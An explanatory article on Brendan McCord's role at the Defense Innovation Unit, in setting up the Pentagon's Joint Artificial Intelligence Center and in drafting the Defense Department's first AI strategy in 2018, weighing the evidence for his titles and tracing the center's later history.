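# Brendan McCord's role in the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and its first AI strategy

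## How McCord came to work on AI at the Pentagon

Brendan McCord is an American technology entrepreneur and the founder of the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that trains "philosopher-builders" for the age of AI, according to the speaker's note for *Unfinished Revolutions*, a Schwarzman Centre event at Oxford. In 2018 he worked for the US Department of Defense (DoD), where he helped set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office meant to speed the use of AI across the armed services, and helped write the department's first AI strategy. He had left the department by the summer of 2019.

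McCord's time at the Pentagon was short, but most descriptions of him still mention it. The Mercatus Center, where he is a board member, calls him "principal founder" of the Defense Department's first applied AI organization and "author" of its first AI strategy on its *Brendan McCord* page. Brookings calls him only "an author" of the strategy. These titles give him standing when he talks about how governments should adopt AI.

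McCord gave his fullest account in an August 2019 interview with the journalist Craig Smith for the podcast Eye on AI. By then he had spent more than 600 days underwater as a submarine officer and had studied at MIT and Harvard Business School. CNAS, the think tank that hosted him as a fellow, also lists in *Brendan McCord* a period as a technology investor at Lux Capital and a job leading deep learning researchers at a start-up backed by Bill Gates.

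### From research to use

McCord told Smith that he joined the Pentagon because of a speech he had attended three or four years earlier. In it, Ash Carter, defense secretary from 2015 to early 2017, described the department as being at an inflection point in AI, which McCord took as a call to join.

Until then, by McCord's account, the department had spent about five decades treating AI as "a research concern almost entirely". Most of that research ran through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and he credited the agency's work with leading to digital assistants and self-driving cars. In a slide deck on its AI strategy, DARPA (2018) divided the history of AI into waves. The first relied on knowledge that experts wrote into programs by hand, and the second on machine learning, in which programs pick up patterns from data. A third wave was to follow, and Air University reported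 that the agency's director told senators in 2019 about a $2 billion investment in AI. McCord thought the department lacked a way to turn such technology into decisions and results as fast as it was advancing.

Much of that technology now came from companies. Michael Brown (2019), the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), told the Senate in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives within the Defense Innovation Unit* that the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development in 1960 and business paid for 33%. By 2016, the government's share had fallen to 24% and business's share had risen to 67%.

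Carter had opened DIU in Silicon Valley in 2015 to deal with this, first under the name DIUx, with the x standing for "Experimental". The unit looks for commercial products that might solve a military problem, pays for a prototype, and tries to get the result into use within about two years. It mainly uses a kind of contract that falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. Brown explained that a young company can run out of money while waiting for a contract under those rules. By March 2019 DIU had signed up 103 companies, 43 of which had never worked for the department before.

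McCord came in as a technical appointee and became head of machine learning. In the interview, he briefly described the job, listing open-source projects and big datasets, speed records for training neural networks, a part in managing Google's work on Project Maven, and a game-solving program for military planners. Only one of these has a public document with his name on it.

### Satellite images and a speed record

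That document is *xView* (2018), a paper on a dataset of satellite photographs. Lam, Kuzma and their colleagues, who wrote it, came from DIU, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the satellite company DigitalGlobe. McCord is the last of the eight authors listed, a position that often goes to the head of a team.

The dataset is used to train and test programs for object detection, which means finding each object in a picture, drawing a box around it and naming it. These programs learn from labeled examples, but in 2018 nearly all public satellite imagery was unlabeled. The labeled sets tended to cover only one or two kinds of object, or only a few places. xView has about a million labeled objects in 60 classes, spread over 1,400 square kilometers of ground. Each pixel covers 30 centimeters, so the smallest objects, which are about three meters long, are about ten pixels across.

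People drew all the boxes, one square kilometer at a time. Their co-workers and then their supervisors checked the results. Finally, experts (some of them authors of the paper) labeled six squares from each batch and compared their boxes with the workers'. To pass, the workers needed to have found 95% of the objects the experts found, and 75% of the workers' boxes had to match an expert's box. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered together.

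Lam and colleagues then tried a standard detection program on the data, and it did badly. It scored about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages accuracy over all classes, and 0.26 after they trained it on image tiles of several sizes. It detected planes on runways fairly easily but scored below 0.01 on pickup trucks, even with more than a thousand examples to learn from.

DIU used the data in a public competition, the xView Challenge, later in 2018. Brown told the Senate that it drew more than 4,000 submissions from 100 participants, and that emergency staff used the winning program after Hurricane Florence to spot flooded areas and impassable roads. He also said that the best entries were "300 percent more accurate" than the government's baseline. Taken literally, that means four times the baseline score, but four times 0.26 exceeds the scale's maximum, so Brown must have meant a weaker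 baseline or a different measure. Researchers were still testing detectors on the dataset in 2025, when *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* described its crowded and very uneven labels as a difficulty for the models.

The speed record also clearly matches a published result, though that result doesn't name McCord. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs, and teams commonly measured training speed by how long a network took to reach a fixed accuracy on it. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, reported that he, Andrew Shaw and the DIU researcher Yaroslav Bulatov had reached 93% accuracy in 18 minutes. They used 16 machines rented from Amazon's public cloud, with 128 graphics processors in total, at a cost of about $40. Google's best entry in a recent competition had taken around half an hour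 with the same number of processors, of a type unavailable to outsiders.

Some of the gain came from simple changes to the training. The team began with small versions of the pictures and moved to larger ones as the network improved. They also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to a square when testing the network, which alone cut the time to the target by 23%. DIU's contribution included nexus-scheduler, a program that starts many rented machines for one experiment and keeps track of them.

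It was a record for publicly available computers only. The Chinese company Tencent had already trained on ImageNet in under seven minutes, with 2,048 processors. McCord made the same qualification in 2019, when he spoke of records "on public infrastructure", so he almost certainly meant this project or others like it. His own role is less clear. Howard credits Bulatov, who also co-wrote the xView paper, and does not mention McCord, who presumably oversaw the work as head of machine learning. The approach has an obvious appeal for a defense office, because a team that can rent computing by the hour does not need to buy a supercomputer first.

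### A poker program for military planners

McCord described the game-solving project as applying a "non-deep learning, imperfect information, game-solving AI to a military planning challenge". He did not name the company or the problem. The description fits Strategy Robot, which Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University founded to bring his poker research to military users.

Sandholm's best-known program is Libratus. In 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four top professionals and finished $1,776,250 ahead in simulated money, according to Nautilus. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so a poker program cannot just search for the best reply to a known position, as a chess program does. A good strategy has to mix its moves so that the opponent learns little from them. Libratus computed a rough strategy for a simplified version of the whole game in advance,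 then solved the part of the game it had reached in much more detail during play. Little of this is specific to cards, and Sandholm and his co-author Noam Brown described the techniques as "largely domain independent" in an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University.

A military planner also faces an enemy whose forces and intentions are partly hidden. According to a trade magazine report, Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, DIU awarded Strategy Robot a $10 million contract in August 2018 to apply the methods to military simulations. According to the summary of a later contract, in HigherGov's *FA864921C0006*, the company had been working since November 2018 on a class of Air Force planning problems for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. The summary describes planners as relying on tabletop exercises or gut feeling,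 and so exploring only a small part of what either side might do. The Air Force paid a further $2.7 million from December 2020 to extend the work to more general problems.

Brown also told the Senate about a DIU prototype for "strategic reasoning", which was to map chains of likely events and develop alternative strategies. All this agrees with McCord's description, but his name doesn't appear in any of it, so the match is only an inference, though a strong one. DIU made the award two months after the department created the JAIC, when McCord's work was already turning toward the new center and the strategy, so he may have had more to do with choosing the project than with running it.

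### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is the best-known item on McCord's list and the one he had least control over. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, created it on April 26, 2017 in a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones were sending back far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's first task was to use software to find and label objects in that video for the campaign against the Islamic State, and to fit the software into existing military systems in 90-day rounds.

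The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed it, and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, ran it from day to day. Cukor said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the software was meant to look for 38 classes of objects and eventually let an analyst do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

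Cukor wanted Google to work on Maven. The reporter Katrina Manson, whose history of Maven draws on a year of weekly talks with Cukor, told the story to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Cukor tried Google's two leading AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed. It was to supply the detection software and a sort of Google Earth for war, a map display on which the results would appear.

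Google kept the deal quiet. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) shows that the contract went through another company, ECS Federal, and that Google expected to earn $15 million over 18 months. Its sales staff hoped for much more because they thought the program's budget would grow to $250 million a year. In October 2017, Google engineers visited an Air Force base in California to meet the analysts who would test the software.

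McCord said that he "helped manage the Google effort". The CNAS biography, which dates from his time at DIU, says he supported Maven. The two accounts agree and suggest that he had a secondary role, on loan from another office. More detail is hard to find because the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, as Lawfare points out, and outsiders have had little information besides Manson's book.

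News of the contract broke in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in April asking the company to drop it because "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Google Cloud head Diane Greene told staff that the company would let the contract run out in March 2019 and not seek another, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Maven continued without Google. Cukor turned to the data company Palantir for the display, and Manson reports that every US combatant command now uses the resulting system.

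Smith asked McCord in 2019 whether the need to win over the public before working with industry was holding the United States back. McCord thought that cooperation between government and business was in a "pretty wanting spot", and said of Maven that "we probably took steps forward and took steps backward". He did not specify the steps, but he presumably meant that Maven got engineers from a leading AI company working alongside Air Force analysts within months, then publicly lost their help. Brown thought the ethical dispute was overrated. He told the Senate that most AI companies were willing partners and that poor commercial terms deterred more of them than ethical objections did.

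At Google, at least, the step backward did not last. The company removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when word of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand, but this time management did not give way.

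## Setting up the Joint AI Center

The idea of a central AI office for the whole department predated Maven, which dealt with a single task. In October 2016, six months before Maven began, the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), a panel of outside technologists that advises the defense secretary, recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI, according to *JAIC*, a commentary from the AI governance institute GovAI.

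Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told a House committee on April 12, 2018 that he was considering a joint office to bring the department's AI efforts together (Defense Daily, *DoD May Form Joint Office On Artificial Intelligence*). The next day Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, said his organization was working out how to structure it (Doubleday 2018, *Pentagon to establish Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*). By June, the department had instead given the center to its chief information officer, who oversees its computing and networks, and Griffin had no clear role in it. That decision fits McCord's view that the department was good at AI research but slow to put the results to use.

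### The founding memo

Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, created the JAIC in a memo on June 27, 2018. He put it under Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, who had previously run technology at the bank JPMorgan Chase on a budget of more than $9 billion. According to the law firm Covington (2018), Shanahan gave the center four tasks. The center was to launch National Mission Initiatives (NMIs), large projects on urgent problems that several services share. It was also to build a common foundation of tools, data and expertise for the whole department, to work with companies, universities and allies, and to help write rules and standards for military AI.

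The center's authority was narrow. Other parts of the department had to coordinate with it on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. Below that threshold, Shanahan only "highly encouraged" them to cooperate. Google's share of Maven, at about $10 million a year, would have fallen below the threshold on its own. In *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, Deasy (2018) told a House subcommittee that the JAIC would not run the services' AI projects or control their funding, though he expected it to take a greater role "over time, when properly resourced".

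It also started with little money. Shanahan gave Deasy 30 days to propose the first NMIs, a budget and a list of the staff he needed. He wanted the projects to start within 90 days, by late September, just before the 2018 budget year ended. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) noted that Congress might have to approve moving 2018 money from other uses and was already working on the 2019 spending bills. Robert Work, who had since left office, welcomed the center but called its initial funding "quite modest".

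### McCord presents the center

Two weeks after the memo, on July 11, McCord presented the JAIC to the Defense Innovation Board at DIU's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Doubleday (2018), in *Military's new AI center aims to accelerate fielding, attract 'world-class' talent*, still gave his title as head of machine learning at DIU. According to the department's own report of the meeting, by Ferdinando (2018), in *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*, McCord named four themes for the center:

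- getting better at translating AI into decisions and impact
- developing the department's partnerships with industry, universities and allies
- attracting and training very good people
- supporting the National Defense Strategy, the department's main planning document

By autumn he had a title at the center itself. FedScoop's *Leadership offers a few clues* and Defense Daily's *Lead Official Details Mission Of Pentagon’s New AI Center* both called him the JAIC's "chief architect" when they covered his Wednesday talk at an Nvidia conference in Washington. Edwards (2018), in *NVIDIA to Host Forums, Hands-On Training in AI, Deep Learning*, gives the conference dates as October 22 to 24, so the talk was on October 24.

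McCord used the talk to introduce the NMIs. He said the first was already under way and dealt with natural disasters, starting with floods and wildfires. During Hurricane Florence that September, a JAIC team had worked with other agencies on a prototype to help find people and inspect damaged infrastructure. McCord would not tell FedScoop how it worked and called it "a very humble first start". The prototype may have used the winning program from the xView Challenge, which was also used in the relief effort.

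Patrick Shanahan had wanted Maven to be the first NMI. Talking about hurricanes made it much easier for McCord to introduce the center to a technology industry audience, five months after Google had decided to leave Maven. In December, Deasy called disaster relief an "inspiring, societally-beneficial, life-saving mission" that could bring in companies and universities.

McCord told FedScoop in October that the JAIC had about 40 people on loan from other parts of the department. In December Deasy told the House Armed Services Committee that the team had "nearly 30" people (*Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, 2019), though he may have left out some of those on loan. He also said he had recently told an audience from 380 companies and universities that the center was "open for business".

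The center's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, arrived around the new year. He had directed Maven and is not related to Patrick Shanahan. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written testimony to the Senate on March 12, 2019, Jack Shanahan (2019) said he had held the job for "a little over two months". McCord told Smith that August he had left the department "earlier this year", so the two men probably overlapped at the center for a few months at most.

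### Who founded it

Brookings calls McCord the "founder" of the JAIC, and the Mercatus Center calls him its "principal founder." But the entrepreneur Steve Blank wrote that Jack Shanahan, who spoke to Blank's Stanford class in the fall of 2020, founded the center. In Blank's paraphrase of the talk, Shanahan recalled that he "was chartered to stand up the JAIC" by a memo that gave him no people, money or offices, and that Maven became the basis for the center's work.

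Jack Shanahan's account leaves out the half-year before he arrived. By then the center had a few dozen people, a design and its first missions. His account is also imprecise about dates. He described Work, as deputy secretary, pushing to go beyond intelligence after "a couple of years" of Maven, but Maven was only 14 months old when Patrick Shanahan signed the memo, and Work had already left. Jack Shanahan was right about Maven's influence, though. Before he took over, Deasy told Congress that Maven had "directly informed" the center's approach and had supplied its first data, tools and templates for contracts and testing.

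The best evidence of McCord's role is that later testimony by others closely matches his own. In July 2018 he told the board that AI had "the potential to be an enabling layer across nearly everything", and listed uses from maintaining equipment and training troops to back offices and disaster relief. Deasy's written statement in December has nearly the same sentence and the same list, and so does Shanahan's in March. McCord may have written the passage himself, or he may have been using a text he had drafted with others. Either way, he was helping to set out what the center was for within two weeks of the memo.

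"Chief architect" is therefore the best-supported title, because two trade publications used it while he had the job. "A founder" is fair if it means one of the people who shaped the center before it had a director. "Principal founder" is hard to defend because Patrick Shanahan ordered the center, Deasy was responsible for it, and Jack Shanahan ran it for most of its first two years. The Mercatus biography's other phrase, the department's "first applied AI organization", is also open to question because Maven was applying AI to military work more than a year earlier, although one could reply that Maven was a small team working in a single field, while the JAIC covered the whole department. McCord himself claimed less in 2019, when he told Smith that his role at DIU "led to strategy development and to the formation of a new team".

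### The design

McCord told Smith that the department had over 600 AI projects, each with its own way of handling data, developing software, getting it to users and buying what it needed. He thought this made the work slow and costly.

Griffin had told Congress in April 2018 that there were 592 projects, according to MeriTalk, so the number didn't originate with McCord. A contractor said in June that his company's audit had found 593 where the department believed it had 38, as MeriTalk later reported. A department that had missed more than nine-tenths of its AI projects is unlikely to have been sharing much software among them. Congress had ordered a study of the department's AI work, and the JAIC's director turned to the RAND Corporation for it in December 2018, according to *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2019). By March, RAND had finished a first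 round of data collection across the department.

McCord wanted the projects to share a foundation without being merged or managed centrally. Deasy described this foundation as shared data, reusable tools and software libraries, common standards, and computing both in the cloud and close to the troops who would use it. A team with one problem to solve has little reason to build all that for everyone else, so the center planned to build it through a few large projects of its own, the NMIs.

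To qualify as an NMI, a problem had to be too big for one service and had to need new ways of working as well as new technology. JAIC staff would lead each project, and specialists from the services would join them for a time, then take what they had learned back to their services. Each NMI was to produce a usable tool and pieces of the common foundation. Later, a service or command could run a smaller project of its own, called a Component Mission Initiative, with tools and advice from the JAIC. McCord said the model would be difficult to put in place without a first wave of NMIs.

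Predictive maintenance is an example of how this was supposed to work. It aims to forecast which parts of a machine will fail so that mechanics can replace them first. The JAIC began with the H-60 helicopters (the Black Hawk family) of the Army and its special operations forces. Deasy said it started there because there was enough data to train a model, the center could measure the return on the investment, and Mattis had told the services to get more of their equipment ready for use.

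To build the model, a team would have to decide how to store maintenance records, how to check forecasts against real failures, and where to run the software. A team working on another aircraft could then reuse most of those decisions. Deasy planned to move on to other aircraft and vehicles in this way with DIU, which had already tried predictive maintenance on Air Force and Army equipment.

For disaster relief, Deasy said the JAIC was applying tools and lessons from Maven to hurricanes and wildfires, which makes sense because both Maven and disaster relief involve finding things in aerial images. The other two early NMIs covered intelligence analysis, which was to include Maven itself, and detecting intruders on the department's networks.

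This kind of reuse has a technical limit. Griffin's deputy, Lisa Porter, who testified beside Deasy, warned that AI systems usually do badly on data unlike the data they learned from. A program trained on pictures from the internet, for example, tends to do worse on drone or satellite images. The common foundation could save a new project a lot of work on storage, testing and software, but the project would often still need its own labeled data. Porter pointed out that preparing such data takes an enormous amount of human labor.

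Many of the 600 projects were presumably too small to fall under the $15 million rule, and the JAIC could not make their managers use its tools. It had to build a foundation good enough to persuade them to use it.

### What the center delivered

The JAIC grew quickly. Its budget rose from $89 million in 2019 to $268 million in 2020, and the department planned to spend about $1.6 billion over the next few years, according to a speech by Deasy covered in *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* (Vergun, 2020). By the fall of 2020, the center had about 200 people, including contractors.

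The center also delivered some of what it had promised. Deasy said in September 2020 that mechanics in the Army's special operations aviation regiment were using a JAIC model of engine health on their Black Hawks. That was nearly two years after he announced the project, and Vergun's report has no figures on whether more helicopters were ready to fly. Other JAIC software checked thousands of administrative documents for consistency and accuracy. During the pandemic, the center built a program in a few weeks to forecast supply problems, and the National Guard used it to help states deal with panic buying.

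The common foundation lagged behind these products. In the same speech, Deasy said the JAIC was still "laying the groundwork" for what it now called the Joint Common Foundation, an online environment where any developer in the department could build AI. Jack Shanahan told the Stanford class that the foundation would run on JEDI, a department-wide cloud system that was not yet in place. He thought the foundation would matter more than the center's own products, because 200 people could not change the whole department on their own. He said that without that kind of leverage, the JAIC would "last for a few years and go away".

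Nand Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, told the class that the JAIC was building "one-off products" when he joined about a year and a half earlier. He compared this to "using a peashooter against a tank". He told the officers in charge of the center's missions to act like a sales team and look for needs that several commands shared, so the center could build something once and supply it to all of them.

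This counts against the original plan, because McCord had wanted the NMIs to replace one-off products. Mulchandani had some interest in drawing a sharp contrast with what came before him, and McCord had left by about the time he arrived, so it's hard to say whether the plan was wrong or the center failed to follow it. Building a tool for one urgent mission does seem to have left little time for making its parts useful to other missions. Mulchandani agreed with McCord about the underlying problem. He complained that the department still built separate applications from scratch, so its software did not get cheaper as it built more.

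The center's missions also changed. Deasy said in 2020 that it was focusing more on combat operations, beginning with software to help front-line commanders make decisions. Shanahan had already told the Senate in March 2019 that he was planning a large NMI for 2020 on operations against "peer and near-peer competitors", meaning countries such as China and Russia. The early missions, which involved helicopters and hurricanes, were partly a way to test the method on easier problems.

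### Its successors

The JAIC lasted less than four years as a separate office. In December 2021 the deputy defense secretary created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer, effective February 1, 2022, in a memo included in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*. The new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's office, the Advana data program, and Maven, according to DefenseScoop. Maven's separate place on that list suggests that it never fully moved into the JAIC, although Patrick Shanahan had ordered the move in 2018.

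The CDAO began with a stronger position than the JAIC had, directly under the deputy secretary, but it lost that position in 2025. On August 14, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). This placed the CDAO under the office that in April 2018 had expected to shape the JAIC. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also took control of DIU, and a reorganization in January 2026 confirmed both moves (Breaking Defense, 2026). McCord had worked to set up an AI office outside the research organization, whose head now oversees both of his former offices.

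In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, announced the change on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed President Trump's September order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mean that the office has a more advanced kind of AI, and its existing programs and partnerships continue.

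Maven has outlasted the JAIC. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, ran the project in 2021 and 2022, according to the office's *Leadership* page. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built descendant of the original project, is now the Pentagon's flagship AI software. It has become harder to learn who is responsible for it. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that the office's redesigned website lists only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell her who directs the Maven program.

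## Writing the first defense AI strategy

In June 2018, the department created the JAIC and finished its first AI strategy, a secret annex to that year's National Defense Strategy. Patrick Shanahan approved the strategy, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), and the department sent it to Congress the same month. The public has seen only a 17-page version, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The department released it on February 12, 2019, a day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Jackson (2018) had reported in mid-July, in *Thomas Michelli*, that the release was a few weeks away, so it came later than planned.

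When Smith asked McCord whether the JAIC came out of the strategy, McCord said "That's right." The strategy's public summary came out more than seven months after the center was set up, but Jack Shanahan told the Senate in March 2019 that the department had submitted the classified strategy "in parallel" with setting up the center. GAO's *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, dates the strategy to slightly before the center existed. McCord's answer therefore holds up, although the two were so close together that the department must have planned them at the same time. Someone then updated the text for the public, because the summary describes the JAIC as an existing office.

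### Five lines of effort

The department argued in the summary that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, and that its own systems would become irrelevant without AI. It set out five lines of effort in response.

The first was to use AI in important missions. The department listed four areas: helping commanders understand a situation and choose what to do, warning crews of hidden dangers, predicting when parts will fail, and cutting repetitive office work. It gave priority to tools that take over tedious tasks. It also named a few aircraft and vehicles for predictive maintenance, including the F-35 fighter and the Bradley fighting vehicle, but set no target for how much more often they should be ready for use.

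The next line of effort was a common foundation of shared data and tools for troops to build on. The department expected the most important uses of AI to come from troops experimenting in the field, far from central offices and laboratories. The second half of the summary has a detailed chapter on each of the other four lines of effort, but none on this one. The foundation appears there only as one of the JAIC's jobs, with no date for when it would be available.

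The department promised AI training for senior leaders, project managers and technical staff. It also planned to hire machine learning engineers, data scientists and product managers, and to build a culture that accepts small, early failures. It did not say how many people it would train or hire.

The department made more specific promises to its partners. It offered academics longer and steadier funding so that they would stay in universities and teach. It planned a single portal for companies that wanted to work with it, support for regional clusters of AI firms and universities, and open projects on shared problems such as wildfires. The open projects were meant to help produce "thousands of new AI experts" for public service over the next decade, the closest thing to a numerical goal in the summary. Under the last line of effort, on ethics and safety, the department committed to writing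 a set of principles but set no deadline.

Two weeks after the strategy's release, CNAS's *The White House and Defense Department unveiled AI strategies. Now what?* (2019) called details of execution and funding "noticeably absent" from both the strategy and Trump's order.

The classified version is only somewhat more specific. GAO checked it and the summary together against ten features of a good strategy. A statement of purpose, goals, a commitment to ethics and a plan for the workforce were fully present, and the other six features were partly present. Some activities had milestones and performance measures, which must be in the classified version because the summary has none. The strategy discussed resources in general terms, and a JAIC official told GAO that the department had not yet determined them when it issued the document. The strategy also listed risks of AI without explaining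 how to reduce them.

In September 2018 Patrick Shanahan ordered the services and some of the commands to write their own annexes, but he did not tell them what to include. GAO looked at nine related strategies and plans from across the department and found that none fully set out its costs. A Navy official admitted that some actions in the Navy's annex were proposals that nobody carried out.

In 2018, the department could hardly have worked out what a coordinated program would cost, because it did not know how many AI projects it had. That excuse was much weaker by 2020, when several of the later plans appeared.

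### Small teams and early delivery

In the Eye on AI interview, McCord picked out three aspects of the strategy: organization, quick delivery, and leadership in military ethics and AI safety. He thought much of its insight was about "the art of organization", by which he meant letting separate projects grow on a common foundation. He left the workforce and partnerships out of the three but came back to both when he discussed what the country as a whole should do.

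He described quick delivery as a sequence that Silicon Valley companies follow, and that national security projects had followed in the past "when it has mattered":

1. Give a small team one specific problem.
2. Put the shipping date first, and work directly with the people who will use the product.
3. Start with something small and put it into use.
4. Improve it in repeated rounds.
5. Expand it until the whole area of work has changed.

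The summary describes a similar process for the JAIC's National Mission Initiatives. After building the first prototypes, the center would turn what it learned into procedures other projects could repeat. It would then distribute the successful prototypes through the department's cloud and help maintain them.

Users took part in this from the start. The department reasoned that new technology changes the work it is meant to help with and brings "new forms of brittleness and error". Researchers needed to hear about such problems immediately, so the JAIC was to break down the usual division between research and operations.

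McCord's version is stricter than the summary, which mentions neither small teams nor a shipping date. Without a date, a team can keep improving a prototype for years and never find out whether anyone wants it. At the launch, however, Jack Shanahan told reporters that the projects on maintenance and disaster relief would deliver their first capabilities over the next six months (Cronk, 2019, *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

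In a briefing that FedScoop covered, Deasy told reporters that the JAIC's success would depend on whether it could create common tools, methods and infrastructure that gave other teams a head start. By that standard, the center was not doing well in September 2020, when its common foundation was still unfinished.

### Ethics and safety

McCord had announced the work on ethics at the Defense Innovation Board meeting in July 2018, a few weeks after Google decided to leave Maven. He said the department was asking the board to help it develop "AI principles for defense for later this year", including "ethics, humanitarian considerations, long-term and short-term AI safety", according to C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018). He also linked the department's use of AI to keeping the peace and protecting Enlightenment values. The strategy's summary mentions peace and individual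 freedom but not the Enlightenment.

In the summary, "safety" mostly means reliability. The department promised to fund research into AI systems that are less prone to accidents, unexpected behavior and bias, and harder to hack or fool. It planned new ways to test them, and more research into AI that can explain its outputs to users. It also cited a 2012 directive that requires weapon designs to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

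The department did not explain what it meant by long-term safety. AI researchers often use the phrase for the risk of losing control of systems much more capable than today's, but the summary does not mention that risk. Its closest statement is a promise to consider "emergent effects", meaning behavior that arises when two or more AI systems interact. This concerns a military because its systems may encounter enemy systems that it could not test them against.

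The board needed 15 months. It interviewed more than 100 people, held public listening sessions and ran two practical exercises with military and intelligence experts. On October 31, 2019, its members unanimously approved five principles, which the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) sets out:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for AI systems and their outcomes.
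- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- **Traceable:** technical experts understand how the systems work and can audit their methods, data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests its safety and security for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut them off if they misbehave.

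The last two principles are closest to what the summary meant by safety, and the shutoff is more concrete than anything in its safety section. The first principle extends the idea of human judgment from weapons to every military use of AI. The board also recommended a dozen technical and organizational measures, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019).

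Deasy said in February 2019 that the JAIC could keep setting itself up while the board dealt with the "big questions". The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and later published a plan to implement them, as HSToday recounts.

McCord seems to have been involved in the principles only at the beginning. He announced the request to the board and may have helped frame it. In its account of the vote, the department said only that "DOD leadership" gave the board the task, and did not mention him. He had left the department months before the vote.

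### Who wrote it

Smith introduced McCord to listeners as the man "who wrote the Pentagon's AI strategy". The Mercatus Center calls him the strategy's "author", and Brookings calls him "an author". *Brendan McCord on Going Big with AI* (Gentry, 2025) makes the most modest claim, that McCord "helped write" it.

Smith told McCord that he had seen him called the architect of the strategy and asked what that meant. McCord did not explicitly claim the title. He recounted the history of AI at the department and then said "we created a strategy", without saying who else was involved or which parts were his. The title may be a mix-up, since Defense Daily had called him "chief architect" of the JAIC in 2018, rather than of the strategy.

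The strategy's summary names no drafters, and GAO found that the strategy doesn't discuss how the department developed it. GAO says the department's chief information officer developed the strategy and the JAIC later took it over. McCord was still head of machine learning at DIU in July 2018, according to Ferdinando, so he probably contributed from outside the chief information officer's office.

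The research office had also been planning for AI before the chief information officer took charge. In early 2018 Mary Miller, then its acting head, told a House committee about weekly meetings on AI that typically drew more than 150 people from over 40 organizations. Federal News Network reported that the participants were shaping a plan that covered the workforce, command and control, intelligence analysis, and teams of people and machines. Miller said the ultimate goal was to make the military more lethal. The summary has much of the same content but omits the language about lethality, which is unsurprising in a document partly addressed to technology companies after the Maven protests.

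Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall* credits Beall, the JAIC's first head of strategy and policy, with leading the design of the department's "AI Education and Strategy". This most likely refers to the AI Education Strategy that the JAIC issued in 2020, rather than the 2018 strategy. An earlier biography, ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, describes his work at the center without mentioning the 2018 strategy.

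The wording of the documents offers some support for the claim that McCord helped write the strategy. His July 2018 phrase about ethics, humanitarian considerations and safety appears almost unchanged in the summary seven months later, and again in Jack Shanahan's testimony. This doesn't prove that he wrote the phrase, because the strategy had already gone to Congress and he could have been quoting it. But he clearly knew the text well and had permission to present its ideas in public when few people outside the department had seen it. It is fair to call him "an author" or to say he "helped write" the strategy, but so many offices had a stake in it that he is very unlikely to have written it alone.

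### What later strategies kept

By early 2022, JAIC officials were drafting an update to the strategy. The center's director told GAO that the department needed one because the center's focus was shifting from getting people to adopt AI to integrating it across the force. The JAIC closed before the update appeared, and in November 2023 the CDAO published a single strategy for data, analytics and AI. It still emphasized fast delivery and close contact between developers and users.

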